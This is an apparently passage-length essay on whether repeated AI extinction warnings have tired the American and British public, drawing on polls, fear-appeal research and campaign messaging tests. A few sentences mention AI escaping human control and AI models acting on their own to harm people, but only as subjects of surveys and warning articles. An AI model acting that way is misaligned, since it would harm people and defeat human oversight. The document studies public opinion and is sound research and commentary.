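Events after the post also helped by giving journalists more reasons to write about the subject. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing for slower development, and that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea, as did Elon Musk. It also reports that President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction and later called such fears a hoax. On 15 September Siegler (2026), in *AI's "No Fate" Future*, complained that hardly a few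 hours passed without a warning from someone at a leading AI company. Siegler's family had not tuned out, however, and kept sending messages about the subject.

### After September

There is much less evidence on whether this attention lasted. Trippenbach and colleagues used searches for "AI extinction" to show how little curiosity the warnings of 2023 aroused. Weekly figures for the same search from September to December 2026, compared with searches for AI in general, would show whether people stayed curious about extinction or just about AI. A count of news stories would show how long editors, rather than the public, stayed interested.

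Individual accounts point in both directions. Wennerberg (2026) wrote in November, in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, that very few people outside a small community take them seriously. At a book talk, Wennerberg had asked why activists who worry about extinction seemed so disconnected from people protesting against data centres, and the audience laughed.

In *I, for One, Welcome Our Shirt-Folding Overlords*, the comedian Michael Ian Black (2026) describes a new absorption in AI and two weeks of reading and watching everything about it, prompted partly by the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. After listening to this on the phone for fifteen minutes, a friend, who may have tired of the subject by then, told Black, "You sound like somebody who just converted to a religion." One comedian's experience is weak evidence about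 the public, but it suggests that an AI achievement can bring in a new audience without a new warning.

### The same question asked again

Polls show what people believe better than view counts do, as long as the pollster repeats the same question. Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI is rare because most surveys provide only a snapshot.

The most useful polling series comes from YouGov, which has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI could end humanity. The table shows the share who were very or somewhat concerned.

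| Date | Concerned about AI ending the human race |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

The first figure comes from YouGov (2023), which surveyed 20,810 adults on 3 April, and the second from a smaller YouGov poll that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports the third, and YouGov (2025) gives the last two.

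The ten-point fall in concern between April 2023 and late 2024 is the best polling evidence that people tuned out. It is too large to be chance, and it followed the first big wave of warnings. But people may instead have forgotten the warnings. The April poll took place within weeks of the letter asking for a six-month pause in AI training, when the subject was fresh. If warnings became less prominent in 2024, as the "we moved on" account implies, concern may have dropped because people were hearing less about extinction. Even the effect of repeated climate messages had mostly worn off after eight weeks.

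The later rise shows that the loss of concern wasn't permanent. The increase from 37% to 43% in three months is only slightly larger than chance would easily produce, but later results also suggest a rise. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September 2026, reports that concern had risen from 42% in 2023 to 61% among liberals and gone from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Unless moderates became much less concerned, the national figure is now higher than in 2023.

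The YouGov results aren't perfectly comparable, even with identical wording. YouGov carried out each of the 2023 polls in a single day, and the 2025 survey also covered subjects such as deepfakes and job losses. People who have just thought about several other dangers may answer a question about extinction differently. The question is also ambiguous. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely might say "very concerned" because it would be so terrible, or "not very concerned" because they don't expect it to happen.

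The split between liberals and conservatives, which resembles the one over climate change, is hard to explain as fatigue. Conservatives heard many of the same warnings, and about as many of them are concerned as in 2023. Liberals had presumably heard more warnings than ever by September, yet they were much more concerned than before.

### Two longer-running measures

Pew Research Center asks more broadly, without mentioning extinction, whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

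Almost all of the increase came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The warnings may have contributed, but ChatGPT had also just given millions of people their first experience of a capable chatbot. Concern neither rose nor fell over the next three years, as the warnings continued. The latest survey took place in June 2026, so it can't show any effect of September's events.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed mostly the same people twice in 2026, in February–March and June–July. Each survey included about 1,300 people, of whom 1,241 took part in both (*Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report*, 2026).

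| Share of American adults | Feb–March | June–July |
|---|---|---|
| Have heard at least a moderate amount about AI | 78% | 76% |
| Expect AI's impact on the country to be negative | 42% | 39% |
| Think the government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 49% | 61% |

Only the change on data centres is clearly larger than chance would explain. For the expected impact of AI, the researchers put the true change between a fall of 7 points and a rise of 2. They got similar results when they compared each person's two answers. Over four months, the respondents became much more hostile to data centres but barely changed their minds about AI itself, so anger about data centres is a poor measure of fear of extinction.

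A survey that re-interviews the same people could detect fatigue better than the YouGov and Pew polls, because it can show that some people have lost interest even if others have become worried. But the two surveys so far cover only four months, both took place before September, and neither asked about extinction. A third survey of the same people that included YouGov's question would be much more useful than another one-off poll.

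### Why the other polls don't form a trend

Other polls seem to show much larger changes. In October 2025, a Yahoo News survey found that 53% of Americans thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles. In June 2026, The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported that 27% thought extinction from AI was likely. In mid-September, a POLITICO poll by Public First found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported 73%.

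The four polls asked about different things, so they don't show that belief halved over the winter or that it then almost tripled, even though the results suggest both when read in date order.

| Poll | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News, October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| The Argument, June 2026 | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% likely |
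| POLITICO, September 2026 | How large the risk is that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 63% moderate or higher |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | How concerned people are that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at about one in ten, but worries more about rent, could answer three polls differently without changing their mind. They could tell POLITICO's pollster that the risk is moderate, tell Quinnipiac that they are somewhat concerned, and tell The Argument that extinction isn't likely, since they expect humanity to survive nine times out of ten.

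The polls also sampled different groups. The Argument surveyed registered voters, while the others surveyed adults in general.

Quinnipiac's March 2026 and September results also can't be compared directly, because the questions differed. In March, 80% of Americans were concerned about AI in general, while the 73% in September came from a question about human survival. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that concern fell during the loudest month of warnings so far. YouGov's early 2026 figure of 41% doesn't belong in the series above either, because the question was about "a technology" ending the human race and didn't mention AI.

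On the one question Quinnipiac repeated, the share of Americans who think AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, and was 53% in September. The rise came before Coxon's post, and the warnings that followed seem to have made no difference. That isn't surprising, because a person can expect AI to help with her work this year and still think it might kill her in ten years.

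The September polls show that the public did not generally disbelieve the warnings. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry during the week of the warnings. These results are hard to reconcile with *Five levels of AI doom for non-AI doomers* (Sumner, 2026), which said in early October that popular opinion seemed to have settled on AI being "a paper tiger".

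Many people suspect that the warnings are a sales pitch. Tenbarge describes the alarm as a campaign by billionaires to profit from panic, much as Jones does. In the POLITICO poll, 26% of Americans thought AI leaders issued such warnings as marketing, but about half thought the leaders genuinely believed them. Even so, 74% told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. According to Gallup (2026), the share who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, though it is still above the levels of 2023 and 2024. This distrust hasn't stopped most people from telling pollsters that they take the danger seriously.

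### A quarter of voters

People who believe a warning may still rank other problems above it. The Argument, an American magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, and 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of respondents thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

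If 27% of voters thought extinction likely and 25% thought so without ranking AI among their top two priorities, only about 2% both expected extinction and ranked AI that high. So about 7% of the people who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with roughly 5% of everyone else. Both figures are approximate because of rounding, but expecting extinction seems to have made people hardly more likely to treat AI as a priority. Most of the voters who did prioritize AI did not expect extinction, and may have been thinking about jobs or electricity bills.

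The Argument's headline says these voters "don't care", which goes too far. A voter who could pick only two issues might choose the cost of living and health care even if AI ranked third.

Fatigue is a poor explanation for the gap, since the poll doesn't show that these voters ever ranked AI higher. Simple disbelief doesn't explain it either, because they had just said that extinction was likely.

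Their belief may be shallow, though. When YouGov asked Americans in 2023 about possible causes of human extinction, 44% said AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 25% said the same about an alien invasion. Some people will agree that almost anything is "somewhat likely" if a pollster suggests it, and some of The Argument's 27% may have answered just as casually.

Powerlessness could also explain part of the gap. Leila, the librarian who believes the warnings but can't think of anything to do about them, might well leave AI off her list because she only lists problems she thinks politicians can fix. The published results don't show how many voters are like her. To find out, a pollster would have to ask people who expect extinction whether they think anything can prevent it, and how tired they are of hearing about it.

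Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that the danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives. They point out that voters oppose banning automation in most industries but make exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. Jain compares this with abortion, where polls did not show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened. This account fits the low ranking better than fatigue does. Yank-Jacobs acknowledges its uncomfortable implication that it may take a crisis to make people care.

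SmarterArticles offers weaker evidence that AI ranks low among people's concerns. It notes that Gallup's March 2026 survey of domestic worries covered 16 subjects but not AI, and concludes that Gallup had found no reason to include it. But people can't choose a worry that isn't on the list, so the survey is little evidence of how much they worry about AI.

### Marches, letters and votes

The same essay makes the strongest case that belief has not led to action. It argues that if most Americans really expected AI to destroy humanity, there should be responses such as enormous petitions, boycotts and sustained pressure on Congress. Instead, the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety drew about 300 people. PauseAI and Pull the Plug organised the march, which passed the London offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta on 28 February 2026.

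The march can't show that the public failed to respond to the September warnings, because it took place more than six months before Coxon's post. Its turnout of three hundred, though tiny for a city of nine million, is also poor evidence of fatigue. Fatigue should make crowds shrink, but Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI's British branch, said, "Every protest we hold is bigger than the last." It seems more likely that the movement hasn't reached many people than that it has worn them out.

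SmarterArticles also points out that people who say AI may destroy humanity keep using it. In the Yahoo News survey, 85% of chatbot users found chatbots at least somewhat helpful. This isn't much of a contradiction, since giving up a chatbot would do almost nothing to prevent extinction.

Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data-centre projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Lichtenberg quotes. So Americans still have the energy to campaign about AI, but they were mostly worried about local effects. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 72% of those who opposed a data centre in their community gave electricity costs as a reason, 64% gave water use and 41% gave noise. Residents can also attend a planning meeting and see a data centre stopped, but they have no similar way to stop superintelligence.

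Politicians have acted faster than the public. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, and unveiled it on 23 September. Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days of Coxon's post. These statements show that legislators thought the issue worth their time, but not how many constituents had written to their offices.

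Letters would be a better measure of action than votes, because people say in a letter which issue concerns them. It would help to count first-time writers separately from people who had written before. If total letters rose while the people who wrote in 2023 stopped writing, that would mean the campaign was tiring out its earlier supporters even as it attracted new ones.

Americans voted in the midterm elections of November 2026, two months after the surge, but it is hard to tell from the results whether people had tuned out. A voter who backs a candidate critical of AI companies may want cheaper electricity, and one who fears extinction may choose a candidate for their position on health care. Only a survey that asked voters which AI danger, if any, had affected their choice could distinguish votes based on fear of extinction from votes cast for other reasons.

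### The case that people are bored

Robbins's essay makes the best case that most people are unmoved. Robbins noticed that a growing number of friends seemed to believe an apocalypse was coming, but did not find the same feeling among the wider British public, "at least yet". Robbins argues that people express worry when surveys first raise the dangers of AI, but AI had not featured "until now" in the unprompted Ipsos Issues Index.

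Three quarters of Britons say that Britain is becoming a worse place to live, yet 64% feel hopeful about their own future. Robbins thinks fear of the apocalypse is mostly an elite concern, as it was in the England of Æthelred the Unready, when an archbishop preached that the world was nearing its end while ordinary people faced Viking attacks. Robbins also thinks that well-funded American lobbyists, rather than constituents, persuaded a group of lords, MPs and a bishop to write to the prime minister about extinction.

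The American evidence supports much of this. The Argument's 6% and the 300 marchers in London suggest that few people treat extinction as urgent, and the alien-invasion answers are a good reason to be suspicious of surveys that prompt people. A critic could also cite the fall in YouGov's series between 2023 and 2024, which Robbins doesn't mention.

But people who never cared much can't have grown bored, and the friends who inspired the essay had become more alarmed by September 2026, after more than three years of warnings. If those friends are typical of people who follow the subject, fatigue is rare even among those who have heard the most warnings.

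Repeated AI warnings have not made the public as a whole stop noticing or believing them, so the broadest version of apocalypse fatigue is false. If they had, Coxon's post could not have spread as it did, and concern would have kept falling after 2024. Warnings probably haven't steadily eroded belief among conservatives either, since their concern has hardly changed.

A narrower version of the claim could still be true. Some people who were frightened in 2023 may have stopped reading about AI for good, and newcomers could have replaced them in every total. The surge of September 2026 may also tire people in ways that no poll from that month could detect. Campaigners who want the public to rank AI extinction alongside the cost of living have a different problem, since it has never ranked that high and fatigue could not have lowered it much.

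## How much fear to use, and what to ask people to do

Fear appeals are messages that try to persuade people by describing a threat they face. Researchers have tested them for decades, mostly in health campaigns, and their results offer some guidance on how frightening to make an AI warning and what to ask people to do.

### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

Kim Witte's *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992) proposes the extended parallel process model to explain why some frightening messages fail when many others work.

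1. The listener judges how severe the threat is and how likely it is to happen to her. Researchers call the second judgement susceptibility.
2. If the threat seems small, she ignores the message and never considers the remedy.
3. If the threat seems serious, she becomes afraid. She then judges whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether she could carry it out (self-efficacy).
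4. If she thinks it would work and that she could do it, she tries to control the danger. She might look for more information or make a plan.
5. If she doubts either, she tries to control her fear instead, by avoiding the subject, playing it down or rejecting the message.

A leaflet about house fires that recommends a cheap smoke alarm should do well at every step, because fires kill people, anyone's house can burn, alarms work, and most people can fit one. If the leaflet left out the alarm, some readers would be just as frightened and might throw it away to stop thinking about fires. According to ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, people who can't reduce a risk reduce their fear of it instead, by distancing themselves or denying the risk.

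According to the model, a more frightening message works better on people who feel able to act but backfires on people who don't. A campaigner therefore can't choose the right amount of fear without also deciding what to ask people to do.

### Why extinction is a hard case

Extinction is as severe as a threat can get, so a listener's reaction depends mainly on how likely it seems. Owen, who laughed at the scientist on the radio, doesn't expect it to happen, so the model predicts that he will ignore the warning no matter what he is asked to do.

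Efficacy is harder still, because nothing protects one person from AI extinction the way a tetanus vaccine protects whoever gets it, whatever her neighbours do. Leila, the librarian who feels powerless, could easily write a letter, but one letter will hardly affect the odds. An international treaty might affect them a great deal, but she can't sign one. Each action fails one of the model's two tests of efficacy.

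Sandman (2009), in *Climate Change Risk Communication*, distinguishes believing that you can do nothing from believing that no one can do anything. Someone with only the first belief may still think a large group could succeed. This belief in the group, called collective efficacy, matters more for AI extinction than confidence in what one can do alone.

It is also harder to create. Suppose an undecided member of parliament would back a treaty if 200 constituents wrote to her. Leila has the most reason to write if she thinks the total will be close to 200, because her letter would seem wasted if she expected only 20 and unnecessary if she expected 2,000. A campaign that boasts of enormous support could therefore convince her both that the group will win and that it doesn't need her help.

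People who campaigned against nuclear weapons seem to have had this kind of confidence. In 1983, Tyler and McGraw found that antinuclear activists thought nuclear war more likely than the general public did, and worried about it more, but were also more likely to think that citizens could prevent it. Their confidence may have led them to join the movement, or they may have gained it by taking part.

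### What the experiments add up to

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one or none. On average, the frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 of a standard deviation, slightly more than what researchers usually call a small effect.

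The effect was 0.43 when the message included an efficacy statement (a sentence saying that the action works or that people can do it) and 0.21 when it didn't. It was also 0.43 for messages that asked people to do something once, such as get vaccinated, and 0.21 for those that asked for a lasting habit. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the overall average, because the messages with and without efficacy statements mostly came from different experiments on different topics.

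The researchers found no conditions under which fear appeals backfired on average, though some individual experiments showed effects in the opposite direction from what was intended. In one, young people read about HIV. A version that called condoms effective raised their intentions to use them by 0.76 of a standard deviation, while a version that stressed that condoms can fail lowered those intentions by 0.19. Each comparison had only 30 people, so the small drop could easily be chance, but Witte's model predicts the contrast.

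Dolores Albarracín, who worked on the meta-analysis, said in PsyPost's *Fear based appeals effective at changing attitudes and behaviors after all* (2015) that the effect was small and that fear appeals were not a panacea. Albarracín also said that a fear appeal "more than doubles the probability of change", which is hard to reconcile with a difference of 0.29. By the team's formula for converting odds, that difference multiplies the odds of acting by about 1.7. For example, if 20 people in 100 would have acted anyway, about 30 would act after the frightening message.

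More fear doesn't seem to help beyond a certain point. Tannenbaum and colleagues found 21 samples in which researchers compared at least three levels of fear. The most frightening messages did no better than the moderate ones, with a difference of −0.05. The team concluded that extra fear doesn't help or hurt, but the data are consistent with a true difference anywhere from −0.34 to 0.24, so they don't rule out some harm.

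In an experiment reported in *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?*, people who read a more threatening article had no stronger intentions to follow the health advice than people who read a milder one. But the more threatening article raised their sense of threat by only about a tenth of a standard deviation, presumably because they already knew about the danger. Extra fear may also achieve little with someone who has just read that AI may kill everyone, since they may be equally hard to frighten further.

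### Why reviewers disagree about fear

*Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013), a stricter review, reached a more cautious conclusion. It included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and then measured what people did, and six qualified. A stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (by 0.31 of a standard deviation), and higher efficacy changed behaviour only when the threat was high (by 0.71). Peters and colleagues advise campaigners to use threats only when pilot studies have shown that the campaign raises efficacy.

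Part of the disagreement comes from what each team counted as success. Tannenbaum and colleagues combined behaviour with attitudes and intentions, which are easier to change. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes, intentions and information seeking. Only one of the articles measured behaviour, and in that study a frightening flipchart made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

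The teams also treated efficacy differently. Peters and colleagues looked at experiments that deliberately made people feel more or less capable, while Tannenbaum and colleagues recorded whether a message contained an efficacy statement. But people can feel capable without such a statement. A frightening talk about gum disease could work without mentioning toothbrushes, because almost everyone already knows how to brush their teeth. This would help explain why messages with no efficacy statement still had an average effect of 0.21.

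The stricter method is better suited to testing Witte's model, but with only six experiments, one unusual result could change the average. Both reviews support combining a threat with a remedy. They differ on whether to frighten people without offering one, and for AI it seems safer not to. Most people already have some idea of how to avoid gum disease, but far fewer have any idea of how to prevent AI from causing human extinction, so people writing warnings can't assume readers already know a remedy.

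A newer synthesis, *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022), pooled 158 comparisons involving 19,736 people and found an average effect of 0.31 on intentions and behaviour. The effect was larger when messages told people that the action works (0.35) than when they didn't (0.18). It did not differ clearly between messages that told people they could do it (0.29) and those that didn't (0.31).

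The newer analysis is not an independent check on the 2015 result, since it reuses about half of the earlier sample and Albarracín worked on both. It also conflicts with *Sixty years of fear appeal research*, a 2014 review of six meta-analyses, which concluded that raising self-efficacy was especially important. There is too little evidence to resolve the conflict, because Bigsby and Albarracín found just one experiment that varied self-efficacy on its own. Their result still gives campaigners a reason to say more about why a letter would matter than about how easy it is to write.

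Most of these experiments concern health, where people can usually protect themselves. Environmental messages are a closer match to AI warnings, because one person's recycling or letter changes little. Bigsby and Albarracín found an effect of only 0.06 in 11 comparisons about the environment or society. Tannenbaum and colleagues had found 0.24 in 13 samples on such subjects, though with a wide margin of error. Neither figure comes from a test of collective efficacy, but AI warnings will probably work less well than leaflets about cancer.

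### What antinuclear campaigners tried in 1986

In the 1970s and 1980s, the Australian paediatrician Helen Caldicott toured America telling audiences what a small nuclear warhead would do if it exploded over their hall. Insiders called these speeches "bombing runs". Thousands of activists said one of the speeches had drawn them into the antinuclear movement. By 1984, however, someone had interrupted the speech to say, "We know all that, but what can we do?" Jane Wales, who ran the doctors' group Caldicott had revived, thought by then that the speeches' time had passed.

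In *Scared stiff* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 1986), Peter Sandman and JoAnn Valenti argued that most Americans were neither indifferent to nuclear war nor actively terrified of it. They used the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton's term "psychic numbing" to describe how people suppress a fear they can't bear. They thought that frightening such people more would make them more numb.

Sandman and Valenti knew that the experiments seemed to contradict them. Although a famous 1953 study had found that a lecture threatening schoolchildren with oral cancer was less effective than a milder talk at getting them to brush their teeth, two reviews from the 1980s concluded that scarier messages worked better. Sandman and Valenti replied that researchers had mostly tested people who cared little about the danger to begin with. Pictures of burning houses may sell smoke alarms, they wrote, but are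 no use to someone whose house is on fire. For ethical reasons, almost nobody had tried to frighten people who were already terrified.

Instead of more fear, they recommended four things.

- Anger at those responsible for the arms race, because anger directs attention outwards and makes fear easier to bear. They did not mean violence.
- Love for particular people and places. An experiment from the 1960s had found that threats to people's families did more to build support for fallout shelters than threats to the individual.
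- Hope, meaning a believable picture of a world without nuclear weapons and achievable steps towards it.
- Action, because people who have done something small look for reasons to justify it. Petitioners had noticed that people were more willing to read a leaflet after signing than before.

They said the first action should be easy and public, and should feel effective. They also wanted intermediate steps, so that someone who had signed a petition could stay involved without giving up every weekend.

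Sandman and Valenti had less evidence for the numbness than for the remedy. They inferred the numbness from polls in which people called the danger dire but reported little fear. Indifferent people could give the same answers. They also called their view of how fear speeches affect different listeners a "wager".

In 2009, Sandman distinguished more carefully between apathy and denial, and thought apathy was much more common, even about climate change. Alarming information makes an apathetic person more interested, at least for a while, and drives a person in denial further away. A campaigner could use people's reactions as a rough test of which group they are in, but would only find out after driving away those in denial. Sandman also warned that people may say they feel powerless because it sounds better than saying they are bored, so a survey that relies on their answers will overcount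 the people who feel powerless.

Sandman's most useful point for an AI campaigner is that people in both states respond when told about something useful they can do. More fear helps with one group and harms the other, but a good request should help with both. If a campaigner doesn't know which group she is addressing, it is therefore safer to improve the request than to make the warning more frightening.

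### Experiments with AI warnings

Several researchers have tested how people respond to a single warning about AI. Johanna, a master's student at Oxford who published her results on an online forum for effective altruists, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles saying that AI could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by escaping human control. One article covered only the dangers, another stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

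| Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|
| Perceived risk of extinction | The fearful article raised it most, then the mixed one, then the hopeful one |
| Support for a federal AI regulator | All three articles raised it, with no significant difference between them |
| Support for a six-month pause in some AI development | The fearful article raised it most |
| Intention to read or talk more about the risks | The fearful and hopeful articles both raised it slightly |

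The fearful article increased the share of readers who rated the risk of extinction "extremely high" from 2% to 9%, but readers also found it less credible, which partly offset its effect. The hopeful article produced the highest average support for regulation, apparently because its readers thought regulation would work better and found the article more believable. The differences in support between the three articles could be due to chance, although a summary posted under the results presents them as evidence that hope works better.

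People who felt more hopeful were less likely to support a pause. Hope that someone else is solving the problem may be a reason to do nothing. Sandman and Valenti wanted people to hope that their own efforts would succeed, but an AI warning that ends with a cheerful account of safety researchers' work could easily lead readers to hope that the researchers will solve the problem instead.

Johanna asks readers to treat the results with caution because the study tested too many things without firm predictions. It also used only one article for each tone, so if the hopeful one was better written, we can't tell whether readers responded to its style or its hopefulness.

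The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of existential risks, ran ten surveys of 50 people each in America and the Netherlands. According to its *Paper Summary*, before and after watching a video or reading an article, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century. Their average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised it by 4.8 points more than articles did. When participants listed possible causes of extinction, an average of 40% placed AI higher afterwards or added it for the first time.

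There was no control group, so the increase may partly reflect people guessing what the researchers hoped to see. Participants answered the same question before and after watching a video, such as Elon Musk's "last warning" about AI, and could guess which way their answers should move. The Observatory did not measure how long the effect lasted. Its staff say that when they asked people to name three possible causes of extinction, more than 90% didn't mention AI. If the participants were similar, most of them, like Marta, had never heard that AI could cause extinction, so we can learn little from their answers about people who have heard the warning fifty times.

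The 97 people who read the "Doomsday" articles in Hou and colleagues' experiment came away thinking that AI was worse for society and that safety testing was less able to prevent harm. Their views on whether AI would replace human workers hardly changed. The question closest to extinction was whether humans could lose control of AI, and the evidence was too weak to show whether their views on it had changed.

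The loss of confidence in safety testing might make a warning less effective. The model predicts that people who believe in the danger but lose faith in one of the remedies will be more avoidant, unless they learn of a better one. One of the passages participants read called for "immediate, proactive measures" without naming any that a reader could take.

All three studies tested a brief exposure, from one video to one packet of articles. None of them recorded what people did afterwards or compared different requests. They show that a warning can make people more worried for at least a few minutes, but that worry may not lead them to do things that take effort. In the 63-country climate study, a gloomy text increased sharing but reduced tree planting.

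### One warning with three endings

Suppose Leila reads this warning in her local paper: "Companies are racing to build AI more capable than any human. Some of their own researchers think it could kill everyone within ten years." She believes it and is frightened. The table shows what Witte's model predicts if the warning stops there, and if it continues in one of two ways.

| Ending | Would the action work? | Could she do it? | Predicted response |
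|---|---|---|---|
| No request | She has only her own belief that nothing would | She can't think of anything to do | She turns the page and tries to forget it |
| "We must act now, before it is too late." | She can't tell, because the warning names no action | She can't tell | She avoids the subject, perhaps more firmly because of the urgency |
| "On 12 March, MPs will vote on whether Britain should seek a treaty banning superintelligence. Our MP is undecided. Last year she changed her mind about closing the library after 300 of us wrote. So far 210 people have promised to write about AI, and we need 90 more by Friday. This page explains what to say." | Probably, since letters have worked on this MP before and a treaty would bind other countries too | Yes, this evening | She writes the letter |

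The vague ending sounds like a request, but it gives Leila nothing to judge. "Support AI safety" and "demand action from your leaders" aren't much better. In the last ending, the campaign asks for one letter by a certain day, which fits the finding that single actions are easier to prompt than habits. The campaign also tells her how many more people it needs, so she can see a use for her letter.

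None of the endings is likely to work on Owen, who doesn't believe the threat and will stop reading before he reaches the request. Tom, who thinks the danger is real but worries more about his rent, might write because it takes little time. A committed campaigner might write after reading any of the three, since she already knows what to do. If a campaign tested the endings only on its supporters, it could wrongly conclude that the request makes no difference.

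These are predictions from a model built mainly for health campaigns. The closest support comes from Goldwert and colleagues' climate experiments, in which the most consistently effective message described campaigns that had succeeded. A campaign could test the predictions cheaply by sending the three versions to randomly chosen parts of its mailing list, with the same link for writing to an MP, and counting the letters each version produces.

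The claims in the specific ending also have to be true. A doctor can look up how well a vaccine works, but nobody knows how far 300 letters would reduce the odds of extinction, so the campaign can't honestly promise that the letters will save anyone's life. It can still say what happened with the library, how many people have promised to write and what the treaty is meant to do.

It also needs a plan for 13 March, whichever way the vote goes. According to Sandman and Valenti, the campaign to freeze nuclear arsenals attracted millions of new activists in 1982 because it offered believable hope. By 1985 many had lost faith in the freeze. Some found other ways to help, but others went back to doing nothing.

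## Which danger to describe, and who should describe it

A campaign that has decided what to ask for still has to say what the danger is. It could tell Leila that AI may kill everyone, that it may take her job, or that it may harm the children who use her library. Even campaigners who fear extinction disagree about which danger to describe.

Trippenbach and colleagues advise warning first about jobs and children. They think extinction warnings put most people off, while pressure over nearer harms could win rules that also make catastrophe less likely, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. They acknowledge that this might not happen, and that a campaign about children could produce only an age limit on chatbots.

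Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, gives nearly the opposite advice in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He wrote it in 2025, shortly before publishing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares thinks people who fear extinction should say so plainly and often, because listeners take their cue from the speaker and are more likely to treat the fear as shameful if the speaker sounds ashamed of it.

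Soares also thinks that asking for little makes warnings of a large danger look like a pretext. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, asked AI companies for little more than annual safety reports. Some politicians described this kind of regulation as a favour to established firms. Soares finds that understandable, because people who really expected everyone to die would be unlikely to ask only for reports. A friend of his who helped write the bill concluded instead that a slightly milder version might have passed. Soares admits that the bill's failure fits both accounts.

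The main evidence for plain speaking is the response to the book. Its authors asked about seven national security professionals for an endorsement. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment. Five out of seven is a good result for a book with that title, but nobody knows whether a milder book would have done worse.

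The two sides also partly have different audiences in mind. Soares describes a dinner where guests talked cautiously about AI helping Iran with nuclear material, until an elected official said that superintelligence wiping everyone out was a much bigger worry. That official didn't need a gentle introduction to the subject. Trippenbach and colleagues want to reach people who will see one sentence on a phone.

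### The 2025 message test

Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes, and surveyed 1,063 Americans about them on 20 and 21 October 2025. In each of 15 questions, people saw four messages drawn at random and chose the most and least compelling reasons to do something like sign a petition or contact a representative. Each person saw a given message about three times, alongside different messages.

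This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything as important. A score of zero means people picked a message as best about as often as they picked it as worst.

| Theme | Result |
|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average score |
| Children | Also high, with the least variation |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest, with most support from Trump voters and the oldest respondents |
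| Inequality | Low, though it did best among people aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | Low, mainly because of one unpopular message; the other two averaged zero |
| Extinction | Lowest average score |

Trippenbach and colleagues write in their summary that extinction did worst in every demographic group, but in their detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

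The theme of the message mattered more than its style. Similarly, Hou and colleagues compared articles that described AI in human terms, as a thing that thinks and decides, with articles that avoided such language. This difference in wording affected readers' views much less than the articles about catastrophe did.

However, the message that ranks last may still be well worth using. For example, 50 readers in 1,000 might write a letter after a message about jobs and 45 after one about extinction. The test measured which message people preferred, not how many would act on each one. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the threat to jobs as a political issue, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme, jobs, may therefore lead more people to retrain than to write letters.

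Three messages are also very few to represent a theme. The unpopular mental health message, in which someone says AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real, pulled down the average for its theme. One badly written sentence about extinction could have lowered the extinction average in the same way.

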